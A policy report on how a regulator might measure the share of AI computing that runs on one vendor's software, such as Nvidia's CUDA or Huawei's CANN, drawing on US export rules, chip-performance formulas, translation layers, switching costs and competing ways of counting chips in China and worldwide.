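# Measuring the share of AI computing that runs on a vendor's software

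## AI chips, their software and what export rules count today

AI models run on specialised chips, and programmers use most of those chips through software supplied by the chip's maker. The best-known platform is CUDA, which the American chip designer Nvidia released in 2007 for its processors. Huawei supplies a Chinese counterpart, CANN, for its Ascend chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its rules count chips and chip performance. Some American officials, however, describe the aim of AI policy as having most of the world's AI computing run on American technology.

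That aim raises the question of whether a regulator could work out what share of AI computing runs on one vendor's software, using reports from the companies that rent out chips and usage data from the tools programmers work with. In this report, *stack share* means the proportion of a stated total of AI computing, in a stated unit and over a stated period, that runs on one vendor's software. No government appears to have written such a share into a rule. The natural starting point is what US rules do count, because any new measure would have to build on those records or replace them.

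### Chips, software and clouds

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, where each entry in the result is a sum of many products. An accelerator computes many thousands of these products at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. Nvidia's GPUs, which began as graphics chips, are the most familiar kind. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job with different designs.

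The software stack connects an AI program to the chip it runs on. Suppose a researcher writes one line of code that multiplies two matrices. The line calls a framework, often PyTorch, which provides building blocks for AI models. The framework picks a fast routine from a library, or a compiler generates one for the chip. A runtime then reserves memory and queues the routine, and a driver passes the instructions to the hardware. PyTorch works with several vendors' chips, but on an Nvidia machine, most of the software beneath it belongs to CUDA.

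Moving code off CUDA can take little work or a great deal, depending on how closely the code is tied to the hardware. A program written entirely in PyTorch may need only a few changed lines to run on another vendor's chip, but making it run fast is harder. Teams that train or serve large models often write their own low-level routines, called kernels, for the steps that take the most time, and tune each one to the memory and timing of a particular Nvidia chip. Those kernels run slowly or not at all on a different chip, so engineers have to rewrite and retune them. They have to do much the same for the code that splits a model across thousands of chips and keeps them in step. The team then has to check its results, because two chips can round numbers differently and small differences can build up over a long training run.

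An organisation with years of CUDA code and staff who know no other platform has a reason to buy Nvidia chips again even when a rival's chips cost less. Tools that translate CUDA code for other chips make switching easier, but they also make it less clear what counts as running on CUDA.

Many users of accelerators rent them from cloud providers, often by the hour, and run their own programs and data on them over the network. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* describes a kind of rental that has worried Washington, in which a Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip rents time on one outside China. Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. A count of shipments into China would include none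 of those chips, but a measure of CUDA's share would include all of them, as long as the Chinese customers ran their code through CUDA.

### Total processing performance

US export rules measure a chip by its *total processing performance*, or TPP. The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls on AI chips. The formula is short:

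TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so by convention it counts as two operations, which explains the formula's factor of 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. Most accelerators can work at several bit lengths, and the chip's TPP is the highest value the formula gives across them.

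Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, makes a convenient example. Its specifications imply about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 8-bit numbers:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip performs half as many steps per second on numbers twice as long, so the answer comes out the same. (Nvidia's brochures also print a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip certain zeros. The export formula leaves that shortcut out.)

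TPP measures a chip's peak speed, so an H200 has a TPP of 15,832 whether it is unused or has been training a model for a month. The amount of work a chip does also depends on how long it runs and on its utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves. A workload is any computing task, such as training a model or serving its answers to users.

### The January 2026 rule: a ratio of shipments

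In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications to export some AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

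As one condition, the exporter must show that the aggregate TPP of the chip exported to China or Macau will be no more than 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers the period from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.

The rule compares shipments of the same chip to China and to American users, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) cancels out, leaving a ratio of units. One H200 may go to China for every two that have gone to American users, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total. American export policy thus already contains a ratio, but it excludes sales to the rest of the world and all rival chips, including Huawei's.

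*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, converts the cap into a number of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips by the end of 2025. CNAS counts two million of those as H200s and assumes that 85% of the H200s, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. Half of that is 850,000, and adding AMD's MI325X brings the ceiling to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

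The 85% is the least certain figure in this calculation. CNAS had no sales records, so it used estimates of where AI supercomputers were located in early 2025 and assumed that H200 sales followed the same pattern. BIS has better data because each applicant must state how many units it has shipped for use in the United States. The 890,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. BIS can refuse a licence or change the cap, and CNAS cites reports that Chinese authorities told customs agents to block H200s and told companies to buy them only when necessary.

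An application to BIS describes the hardware in detail, including the chip's TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. An independent American laboratory must confirm the main specifications before export. The exporter must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and list any intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other places.

BIS has much less information once the chips have arrived. CNAS points out that a Chinese buyer can pass chips on to someone else, and that the list of cloud users depends on companies such as Alibaba reporting their customers even where that conflicts with Communist Party directives, which CNAS considers unrealistic. Any stack share that relied on the same companies' declarations would have the same weakness. Even in an honest, complete application, the exporter does not have to state which software the buyer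 will use or how many hours the chips will run, which are the facts a stack share needs most.

### The November 2026 rule: a limit on rented capacity

For years, renting out a chip fell outside these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the exemption considerably. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while BIS is still collecting comments on it.

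According to another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to certain customers. Those customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Data centres that provided this much to such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

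This is a fixed chip threshold, meaning a legal limit stated as a number of chips or an amount of chip performance. Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the equivalent number of chips. The TPP figures below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H200 | 15,832 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |

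Nvidia commonly supplies the H200 in eight-chip servers, so the limit comes to about 95 servers. The 850,000 H200s that CNAS derives from the January rule's 50% cap would have more than a thousand times as much TPP as the limit. However, the cap applies to total sales of a product, while the limit determines when a data centre's chips need a licence. The table also shows that it takes fewer chips to reach a fixed threshold with each new generation of hardware.

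The amount of computing a customer can do under the limit depends on how long and how heavily it uses the chips. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer that rented just under that amount and ran it at 40% utilisation for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI reported for training GPT-3 in 2020. Over a year it would perform four times as many. The threshold does not take use into account, so a customer that left the same chips idle would be just as close to it.

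Whether an operator exceeds the limit also depends on which sites are counted together. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Under that description, ten unconnected sites that each served Chinese customers with 700 H200s would each stay below the limit, although they would together hold more than nine times the permitted amount. The law firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects of comment.

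Compliance with the rule should produce records that make it easier than before November for a regulator to find out where accelerators are and who rents them. Data centres, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are excluded, but the exporter must file reports to use that exclusion.

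One exemption in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule depends on the type of workload. It covers commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each visitor sees. To rely on it, somebody has to establish that a customer is running a recommender system and not, say, training a language model on the same chips, which cannot be done by counting hardware. Knowing the workload still doesn't identify the software stack, since a recommender system can run on CUDA, CANN or Google's software. The rule covers software associated with the chips as an item that may need a licence, but does not treat it as a quantity to measure.

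Limits expressed as a share also have precedents. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have stopped certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside a group of favoured countries. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, measured that power in aggregate TPP. The November rule rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Researchers have proposed further limits, such as ratios of computing power between countries and thresholds that move over time. The 25% limit concerned where a company puts its chips, and Nvidia's quota concerns whom its partners serve, so neither would measure what share of computing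 runs on CUDA.

### Market share as the goal

At an Amazon Web Services event in Washington on 10 June 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, said that the United States wanted its technology to become the standard and that market share would show whether it had. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported him as saying that if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years, "that's winning in my view". He added that the country did not want its advanced semiconductors going to adversaries.

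Three months later Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said more bluntly that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he meant the whole American "stack" of chips, models and applications, which is broader than the software layers described above. He suggested tracking tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that models process. Axios judged this much harder to do than to propose, particularly for use of the Chinese stack, and advised readers to treat it as an aspiration.

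Sacks and Krishnan described different quantities. If a Chinese company runs a Chinese model on rented Nvidia chips, that is computing on American technology by Sacks's measure. By Krishnan's, the chip is American but the model and the application are Chinese, and it is unclear whether the token counts as American or Chinese. An American model on Google's TPUs is easier to classify because all of it is American, but it adds nothing to CUDA's share. A regulator measuring "market share" would have to choose among these quantities before collecting data.

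The 80% target means little until someone defines what it counts. CNAS cites Epoch AI estimates that 74.4% of the world's AI computing power was in the United States in early 2025, and another 11.5% was in other countries apart from China. If the target refers to computers on American soil, the country was a little short of it when Sacks spoke. If it refers to American technology anywhere in the world, the country had probably passed it already, because American companies designed nearly all the accelerators in use outside China, and those two regions add up to about 86%. This inference rests on rough estimates of installed capacity, which is weak evidence of what those machines ran.

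The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites both aims. When it opened the route for H200 sales, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS press release that the exports would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), combines a commitment to "the global adoption of American technology" with new limits on who may rent that technology.

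The two aims can conflict. Suppose a Chinese developer loses access to 1,000 rented H200s in Malaysia and moves its work to Huawei chips at home. The control has worked by the November rule's count, but American technology has lost a customer and CUDA's share of the world's AI computing has fallen.

People disagree about how often that would happen. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued at the same event that selling American chips to China is self-defeating, because even older chips help China improve its models, which compete for share in another layer of the stack. Krishnan countered, according to Axios, that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress. Janet Egan of CNAS has called it an illusion that chip sales can trap China inside the American technology ecosystem. Each argument is partly a claim about what users do after they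 gain or lose access to a chip, and a reliable stack share, measured every year, would provide some evidence about that. Shipment counts cannot show whether a buyer's programmers stayed with CUDA or used the time to prepare their move to CANN.

American records also don't provide the total needed to calculate a share, because that total includes Chinese chips that never pass through US export control. CNAS found one estimate that Huawei would make 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and another of 600,000 plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. It converted both to H200-equivalents by TPP and averaged them to 390,000, but warned that real output could be much higher. Even an exact production figure wouldn't show how many of the chips were in use. The same problem applies to American chips. BIS can learn how many H200s an exporter has sent to China, but it has no routine way to learn whether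 they were used to train models through CUDA or left in a warehouse.

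## When a workload counts as running on a vendor's software

The numerator of a stack share is the AI computing that runs on the vendor's software, so a regulator has to decide which workloads to count. This is difficult because one AI program can depend on software from several owners. A lab might write its model in PyTorch, which an industry foundation governs, speed up parts of it with a compiler that OpenAI created, and run the result through Nvidia's driver. Whether that workload counts as running on CUDA depends on which layer of software the regulator looks at, and much better evidence is available for some layers than for others.

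### The layers and the traces they leave

Most AI developers work in a framework, at the top of the stack, and no chip maker owns the leading one, PyTorch. Meta's AI lab began PyTorch in 2016, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation has run it since 2022. *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, a May 2025 article by McMahon in the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists Meta, Google, AMD, Nvidia and, since October 2023, Huawei among the foundation's governing members. Google's JAX, another framework popular with large labs, is open source and works on both TPUs and Nvidia chips.

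A framework leaves a list of installed packages and, while a job runs, a process often named just "python". The packages are a clue to which chip the job uses. The standard PyTorch installation is set up for Nvidia chips, while users of Huawei's Ascend chips add Huawei's adapter, torch_npu. Searching a program's code for "cuda" is an unreliable way to identify Nvidia's software, because AMD's version of PyTorch keeps "cuda" as the device name so that old programs run unchanged.

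The compilers are one layer down. XLA, which Google started, compiles JAX programs. Triton, from OpenAI, lets programmers write kernels in a language close to Python and generates code for Nvidia or AMD chips. Both are open source, but the last step in compiling for an Nvidia chip normally uses Nvidia's assembler. Compilers often save finished kernels on disk, labeled with the chip they fit. These files are good evidence for anyone with access to the disk, but a cloud provider usually has no right to look at them.

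Nvidia owns most of the underlying software. Stapleton (2026) reports in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* that CUDA's compiler, driver library and mathematics libraries are all proprietary. The libraries include cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for neural networks, and a program that uses them loads files with recognisable names. The absence of these files is only weak evidence that a program doesn't use CUDA, since a team that writes all its own kernels may never load them.

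Almost every job on an Nvidia chip has to go through Nvidia's runtime or driver. This layer is also the easiest to observe, because the driver keeps a list of the processes using each chip. Huawei's driver works similarly. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, shows the output of Huawei's monitoring tool for an Ascend 950PR. The output includes the chip's name, the tool's version, and the chip's power draw, utilisation and memory use, with a space for the number, name and memory of each running process. The machine's administrator can read all of this without seeing the customer's code, but it doesn't reveal what the process is computing.

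The lowest layer is machine code, the instructions the chip executes. Each vendor has its own format, and an Nvidia chip can't execute code for an Ascend. The format therefore identifies the chip with near certainty, but it doesn't prove that the vendor's software produced the code. Stapleton built an independent toolchain for the machine code of Nvidia's GB10, a chip for desktop AI computers. 新智元's *英伟达护城河塌了？* (2026) describes a more ambitious project by the developer Misa.Z, who spent eight years writing an operating system, EwokOS, with its own graphics drivers. EwokOS includes a CUDA-compatible layer, KUDA, for chips from Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom. An Nvidia chip can thus run without Nvidia's software, although neither project is likely to account for a noticeable amount of data-centre computing.

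### Three candidate definitions

A regulator could draw the line at the chip, at the runtime or at the program's source code:

- Under the *chip definition*, a workload counts if it runs on the vendor's chip.
- Under the *runtime definition*, it counts if it calls the vendor's own runtime or driver while it runs.
- Under the *source definition*, it counts if someone wrote its source code for the vendor's platform.

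The runtime definition includes the word "own" because another company's software can handle a call that a program makes in CUDA's format. Counting every call in that format would measure the popularity of CUDA's interface rather than the use of Nvidia's product.

The source definition needs a limit too. It should cover only the code that users write or maintain themselves, including any kernels they have added. PyTorch contains a great deal of CUDA code, so if the framework's own code counted, a PyTorch job on a Huawei chip might count towards CUDA.

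### Testing the definitions on hard cases

The table gives each definition's verdict on whether a workload belongs in CUDA's share.

| Workload | Chip | Runtime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch model with no CUDA code of its own, on an Nvidia chip | Yes | Yes | No |
| CUDA program converted for AMD, on an AMD chip | No | No | Yes by origin, no by current text |
| CUDA program run through a translation layer on a Kunlunxin chip | No | No | Yes |
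| JAX model on a Google TPU | No | No | No |
| Training a model on Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes | Only with custom CUDA code |
| Serving the same model on Ascend chips through CANN | No | No | No, if the code is written for Ascend or is portable |

The PyTorch case probably covers more everyday work than any other row. McMahon points out that many machine-learning developers no longer code directly in CUDA. The source definition would exclude all their work from CUDA's share, even though that work depends on Nvidia's software.

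Converting a CUDA program to run on AMD chips is mostly renaming, because AMD's HIP platform closely copies CUDA's structure. A tool can replace most CUDA function names with their HIP equivalents, and programmers fix the rest. Once the program runs on an AMD chip, it uses none of Nvidia's software, and only its history shows that it was written for CUDA. An auditor can check the current code more reliably than the history, which is a reason not to count the converted program as running on Nvidia's software. The converted program may still compile for Nvidia chips, because HIP supports both.

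A translation layer runs an unmodified CUDA program on another vendor's chip. It usually supplies a library with the same name as Nvidia's, which the program loads instead. This substitute passes calls to the other chip's driver and translates the program's kernels into that chip's machine code. ZLUDA, an open-source project, does this for AMD hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Solo dev enables running CUDA on AMD hardware in Windows* describes how one developer got several CUDA libraries working on a gaming card this way. A monitoring program that looked only for Nvidia's file names could wrongly count such a job as running on Nvidia's software.

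Kunlunxin, the chip company of the Chinese internet group Baidu, is the reported commercial case. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* says Kunlunxin's translation layers run CUDA code "efficiently", but gives no speed measurements and names no customers who use them. The article's shipment figures allow a rough upper limit on how much these layers could add to CUDA's share. Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 chips in 2025, while Huawei shipped 812,000, or around half of all Chinese-made ones. Chinese suppliers held 41% of the country's AI server market. If market share roughly follows the number of chips, Kunlunxin had about 3% of the market. Even if all its chips ran translated CUDA code, they would add only about three percentage points to CUDA's share of that year's shipments in China under the source definition. Other Chinese chip makers,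 such as Moore Threads and MetaX, also advertise CUDA compatibility, so the combined total could be higher.

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the licence for its CUDA tools, discourages this practice. It prohibits users from decompiling or disassembling the tools' output to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware reported that this clause was in the files installed with CUDA 11.6 but not with 11.4 or 11.5, and that it was probably aimed at ZLUDA and some Chinese chip makers. The clause concerns compiled output, so on its face it doesn't stop developers from converting source code they wrote themselves. A broader clause licenses the tools for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". A company that used Nvidia's tools to build programs for Kunlunxin chips would seem to break that clause, which would give it a reason to hide the translation layer from anyone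 who asked, including a regulator collecting declarations.

A JAX program running on a TPU is easy to exclude from CUDA's share, but whether it counts toward Google's depends on the definition. It counts under the chip and runtime definitions. It probably doesn't under the source definition, because the same program can run on Nvidia chips and so wasn't written specifically for Google's platform. The source definition would therefore give Google a very small share unless its users had written kernels specifically for the TPU.

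### Models that train on one stack and run on another

A model can be trained on one vendor's stack and run on another's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, trained its R1 model on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and McMahon cites reports from April 2025 that it was running a smaller version of R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips. An established way to move a model between stacks is to use ONNX, an open file format for trained models. A developer exports the model from PyTorch and loads it into software for the new chip, though some operations don't export cleanly and engineers have to rewrite them.

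DeepSeek said on 1 December that its more recent V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial user traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each response then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek put the revenue at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices (叶, *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026). The statement is good evidence that a large lab can run a commercial service on Ascend. But it doesn't include the number of chips or the proportion of DeepSeek's traffic they served, so it isn't enough to calculate a stack share, even for DeepSeek alone.

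It is also unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4.1 Flash. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei acknowledged its processors had been used in training the earlier V4, but the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown. V4.1 Flash may therefore have been trained on Nvidia chips and served on Ascend, or its training may have used both.

Such a model has no single stack, so a regulator would have to count its training and its serving as separate workloads. The serving can also be split between stacks. DeepSeek's serving code, DeepInfer, supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Ascend, and Nvidia publishes instructions for running the related V4 Flash on its own chips with vLLM or SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models. If two customers send the same question to the same model, one request may run on CUDA and the other on CANN. Usage figures that list only the model's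 name, such as Krishnan's count of tokens, would not show this difference.

### How chip share and software share can differ

Chip share can be higher or lower than a software share based on source code. Take two data centres that each run 100 jobs of equal size. (Real jobs differ enormously in size, which is why the choice of unit matters.)

The first data centre runs 80 jobs on Nvidia chips and 20 on Ascend chips. Of the Nvidia jobs, 50 are plain PyTorch and 30 contain custom CUDA kernels. None of the Ascend jobs contain CUDA code. Nvidia's chip share is 80%, but CUDA's share under the source definition is 30%. The second data centre runs 20 jobs on Nvidia chips, all with custom CUDA kernels, and 80 on Kunlunxin chips. Of the Kunlunxin jobs, 50 are CUDA programs running through a translation layer. Nvidia's chip share is 20%, but CUDA's share under the source definition is 70%.

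If a regulator pooled the two sites, both measures would equal 50%. Matching national totals therefore would not prove that the measures are interchangeable.

The runtime definition gives a share much closer to that of the chip definition. Nvidia's runtime works only with Nvidia's chips, so the runtime share can't exceed the chip share. The runtime share can be lower if people run Nvidia chips on independent drivers such as Misa.Z's, but for now this is rare enough that the two figures should be almost equal. A regulator that trusted its records of which chips were running, and for how long, could estimate CUDA's runtime share from those records alone. Measuring the software separately would mainly help to catch exceptions, or to show that a chip in the records was doing no work.

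Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, which further complicates measuring its share. A cloud company could in principle modify the code and maintain its own version, and a regulator would have to decide whether that version was still Huawei's software. The same question would arise for CUDA only if Nvidia opened the parts it keeps closed.

### How much CUDA still locks developers in

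Officials who care about market share usually care about dependence, meaning how hard it would be for users to leave. The evidence on this is mixed. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, says that developers who leave CUDA must rewrite their code without knowing how well the new version will perform, and that they lose Nvidia's optimised libraries. It argues that these obstacles reinforce Nvidia's position, because developers tune their code for the chips most people have, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose the same chips. McMahon adds that developers who leave also lose a large community that helps solve problems. Huawei's developer forums were nearly inactive when she compared them with Nvidia's in 2025.

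Few people have estimated how much time and money switching takes. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), an article from ChinaTechNews, reports one researcher's estimate, first published in the South China Morning Post, that moving an established operation to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. This is one person's judgement about an unspecified kind of project, so it is too weak to base a policy on.

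Chinese labs' chip purchases are better documented but harder to interpret. In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic suppliers held more than half of China's AI chip market. In November, *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) quoted an analyst at the research firm Omdia who said that Chinese developers still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. CUDA may be one reason, but Nvidia's best chips are also faster than Huawei's, so a lab with no attachment to CUDA might still choose them.

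DeepSeek's reported failure to train its R2 model on Ascend in 2025 has the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, relying on the Financial Times, attributes the failure to unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limitations of CANN, though DeepSeek never confirmed this account. Slow connections are at least partly a hardware problem. The article also suggests that DeepSeek may have started working with CANN only that spring, in which case inexperience was part of the difficulty.

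Huawei has been trying to make the move cheaper with torch_npu, an adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN. Bruegel thinks the adapter reduces the biggest single cost of switching. When McMahon described it, the adapter was kept outside PyTorch's main code, so PyTorch's developers did not automatically test their changes against it, and an update could break programs on Ascend. Opening CANN's code should help outside programmers find and fix such faults, although Huawei did not at first confirm exactly which parts it was releasing.

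DeepSeek has since done some of the work that individual teams would otherwise have to do. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and for several of its own kernel libraries. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027. Training is also moving to Chinese chips, though more slowly. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five AI models trained on Chinese chips and says a growing number of labs are experimenting with moving earlier phases of training onto them.

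This seems to conflict with Bruegel's statement that Chinese developers continue to report serious usability problems with CANN. But Bruegel cites a Financial Times article from September 2024 for that, and the complaints McMahon collected date from 2024 and early 2025. The more favourable evidence is newer, but much of it comes from DeepSeek, which has unusually skilled engineers and is helping to build the software. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that an ordinary company could make the same move at a reasonable cost.

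In a Sequoia podcast interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that AI models now code well enough to write much of the chip-specific software themselves, which partly removes the software barrier. His interviewer adds that perhaps ten companies build leading models, so each can afford to write kernels for several kinds of chip. Patel expects small teams to keep using shared open-source tools and models, which mostly suit Nvidia chips.

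He also thinks that much of what people call CUDA lock-in has nothing to do with CUDA. Developers choose a model's dimensions to suit particular hardware. According to Patel, DeepSeek shaped the components of its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper chips and those of V4 for both Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's chips, so its models run badly on TPUs. A company that downloads such a model has a reason to rent Nvidia chips even if nobody there has ever written CUDA code. If Patel is right, none of the three definitions captures this kind of dependence, because it lies in the model's design.

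The source definition still comes closest to measuring the work of switching, since a team would have to convert or replace its custom CUDA code. But it is a crude guide, because it counts a program with one small CUDA kernel the same as one with thousands. It also counts a program that already runs well through a translation layer as dependent on CUDA, even though its owner has stopped using Nvidia's chips. Applying the definition would mean inspecting code that companies guard closely.

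From here on, *stack share* refers to the runtime definition, which is easier to apply and fits the plain meaning of running on a vendor's software. Nvidia's share therefore includes plain PyTorch jobs on Nvidia chips but excludes translated CUDA programs. CUDA's share can be high under this definition even if switching costs are low, because many of the PyTorch jobs might need only modest changes to run elsewhere. To measure dependence, a regulator would have to ask a sample of users how much custom code they maintain and what it would cost to move it.

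## Choosing the total and the unit of measurement

Once a regulator has decided which workloads run on a vendor's software, it needs a total to divide them by. It has to decide whose computing to include, whether to include every chip in service or only the latest sales, and whether to count chips, operations or dollars. These choices can change the result more than the definition of "running on CUDA" does. Nvidia's share in China ranges from zero to about two thirds depending on the choices made, and each figure is reasonable for some purpose.

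### Whose computing belongs in the total

A country's AI computing can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use, wherever those are. The choice matters a great deal when companies rent capacity abroad, as Megaspeed's Chinese customers did in Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public set of estimates, sorts chips by owner. Epoch credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and doesn't track where they are. On that basis Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The figure leaves out smuggled chips and everything Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that Epoch estimates for the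 world. (One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022.)

ChinaTalk doesn't calculate Nvidia's share of that computing, but its figures are enough to do so. The calculation below counts all the smuggled chips and all the chips used abroad as Nvidia's, which is roughly right.

| Total | Size in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips China bought legally from abroad or made itself | 1.37 million | 32% |
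| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.82 million | 49% |
| All chips Chinese firms can use, including those abroad | 2.84 million | 67% |

Counting the chips that Chinese firms use remotely in foreign data centres raises Nvidia's share by 18 percentage points. This remote use is also the least certain part of the estimate. Across ChinaTalk's range for it, the share including remote use runs from 62% to 74%. The estimate predates the November 2026 limit on rented capacity. If that rule works as intended, Nvidia's share of the computing Chinese firms use will fall towards its share of the chips inside China.

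A regulator measuring the world total doesn't need to know where each chip is, but could still count a chip twice. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers, so the same chip could appear in both companies' figures. Asking only the best-known AI developers would avoid this double counting but create a worse problem, because most AI computing probably goes to other users, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out.

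A world total also has to include chips that companies build for themselves. Epoch estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in its own TPUs, which amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Until recently Google rented out TPUs but did not sell them, so a conventional market share based on chip sales could miss them altogether. Leaving out these TPUs, about a fifth of the world's capacity, would raise every other vendor's share by a quarter, for example from 60% to 75%.

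### Installed chips and new sales

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said of the company's market share in an interview, "In China, we have now dropped to zero." Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* notes that he meant only direct sales to Chinese customers. Sales are a flow, meaning an amount added over a period, and when they stop, the stock of chips already in service remains.

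China had a substantial stock of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a median estimate of 400,000 H100-equivalents for Nvidia's official sales there since 2022, plus 300,000 to 1.6 million smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. Nvidia also accounted for 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, or 55%, according to data from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*.

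Zero does seem a fair description of Nvidia's official sales to China now. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company would no longer ship its licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, and that its revenue guidance assumes no such sales.

A vendor's share of the stock of chips lags behind its share of new chips. If no Nvidia chips reached China in 2026 and Huawei installed 880,000 H100-equivalents there, the amount Epoch AI expects it to produce this year, Nvidia's share of the chips in China would fall from 49% to 33%. After a second such year, it would still be about 25%. This rough estimate ignores other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and worn-out chips.

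A share of sales can swing much faster. CNAS thought the January rule would allow China to receive at most 850,000 H200s in one year. If China had accepted that many, Nvidia's share of the new capacity supplied by Nvidia and Huawei would have been about half instead of zero. Sales can therefore give a good early sign that buyers are changing vendors, but they don't reliably show what those buyers' programmers use today.

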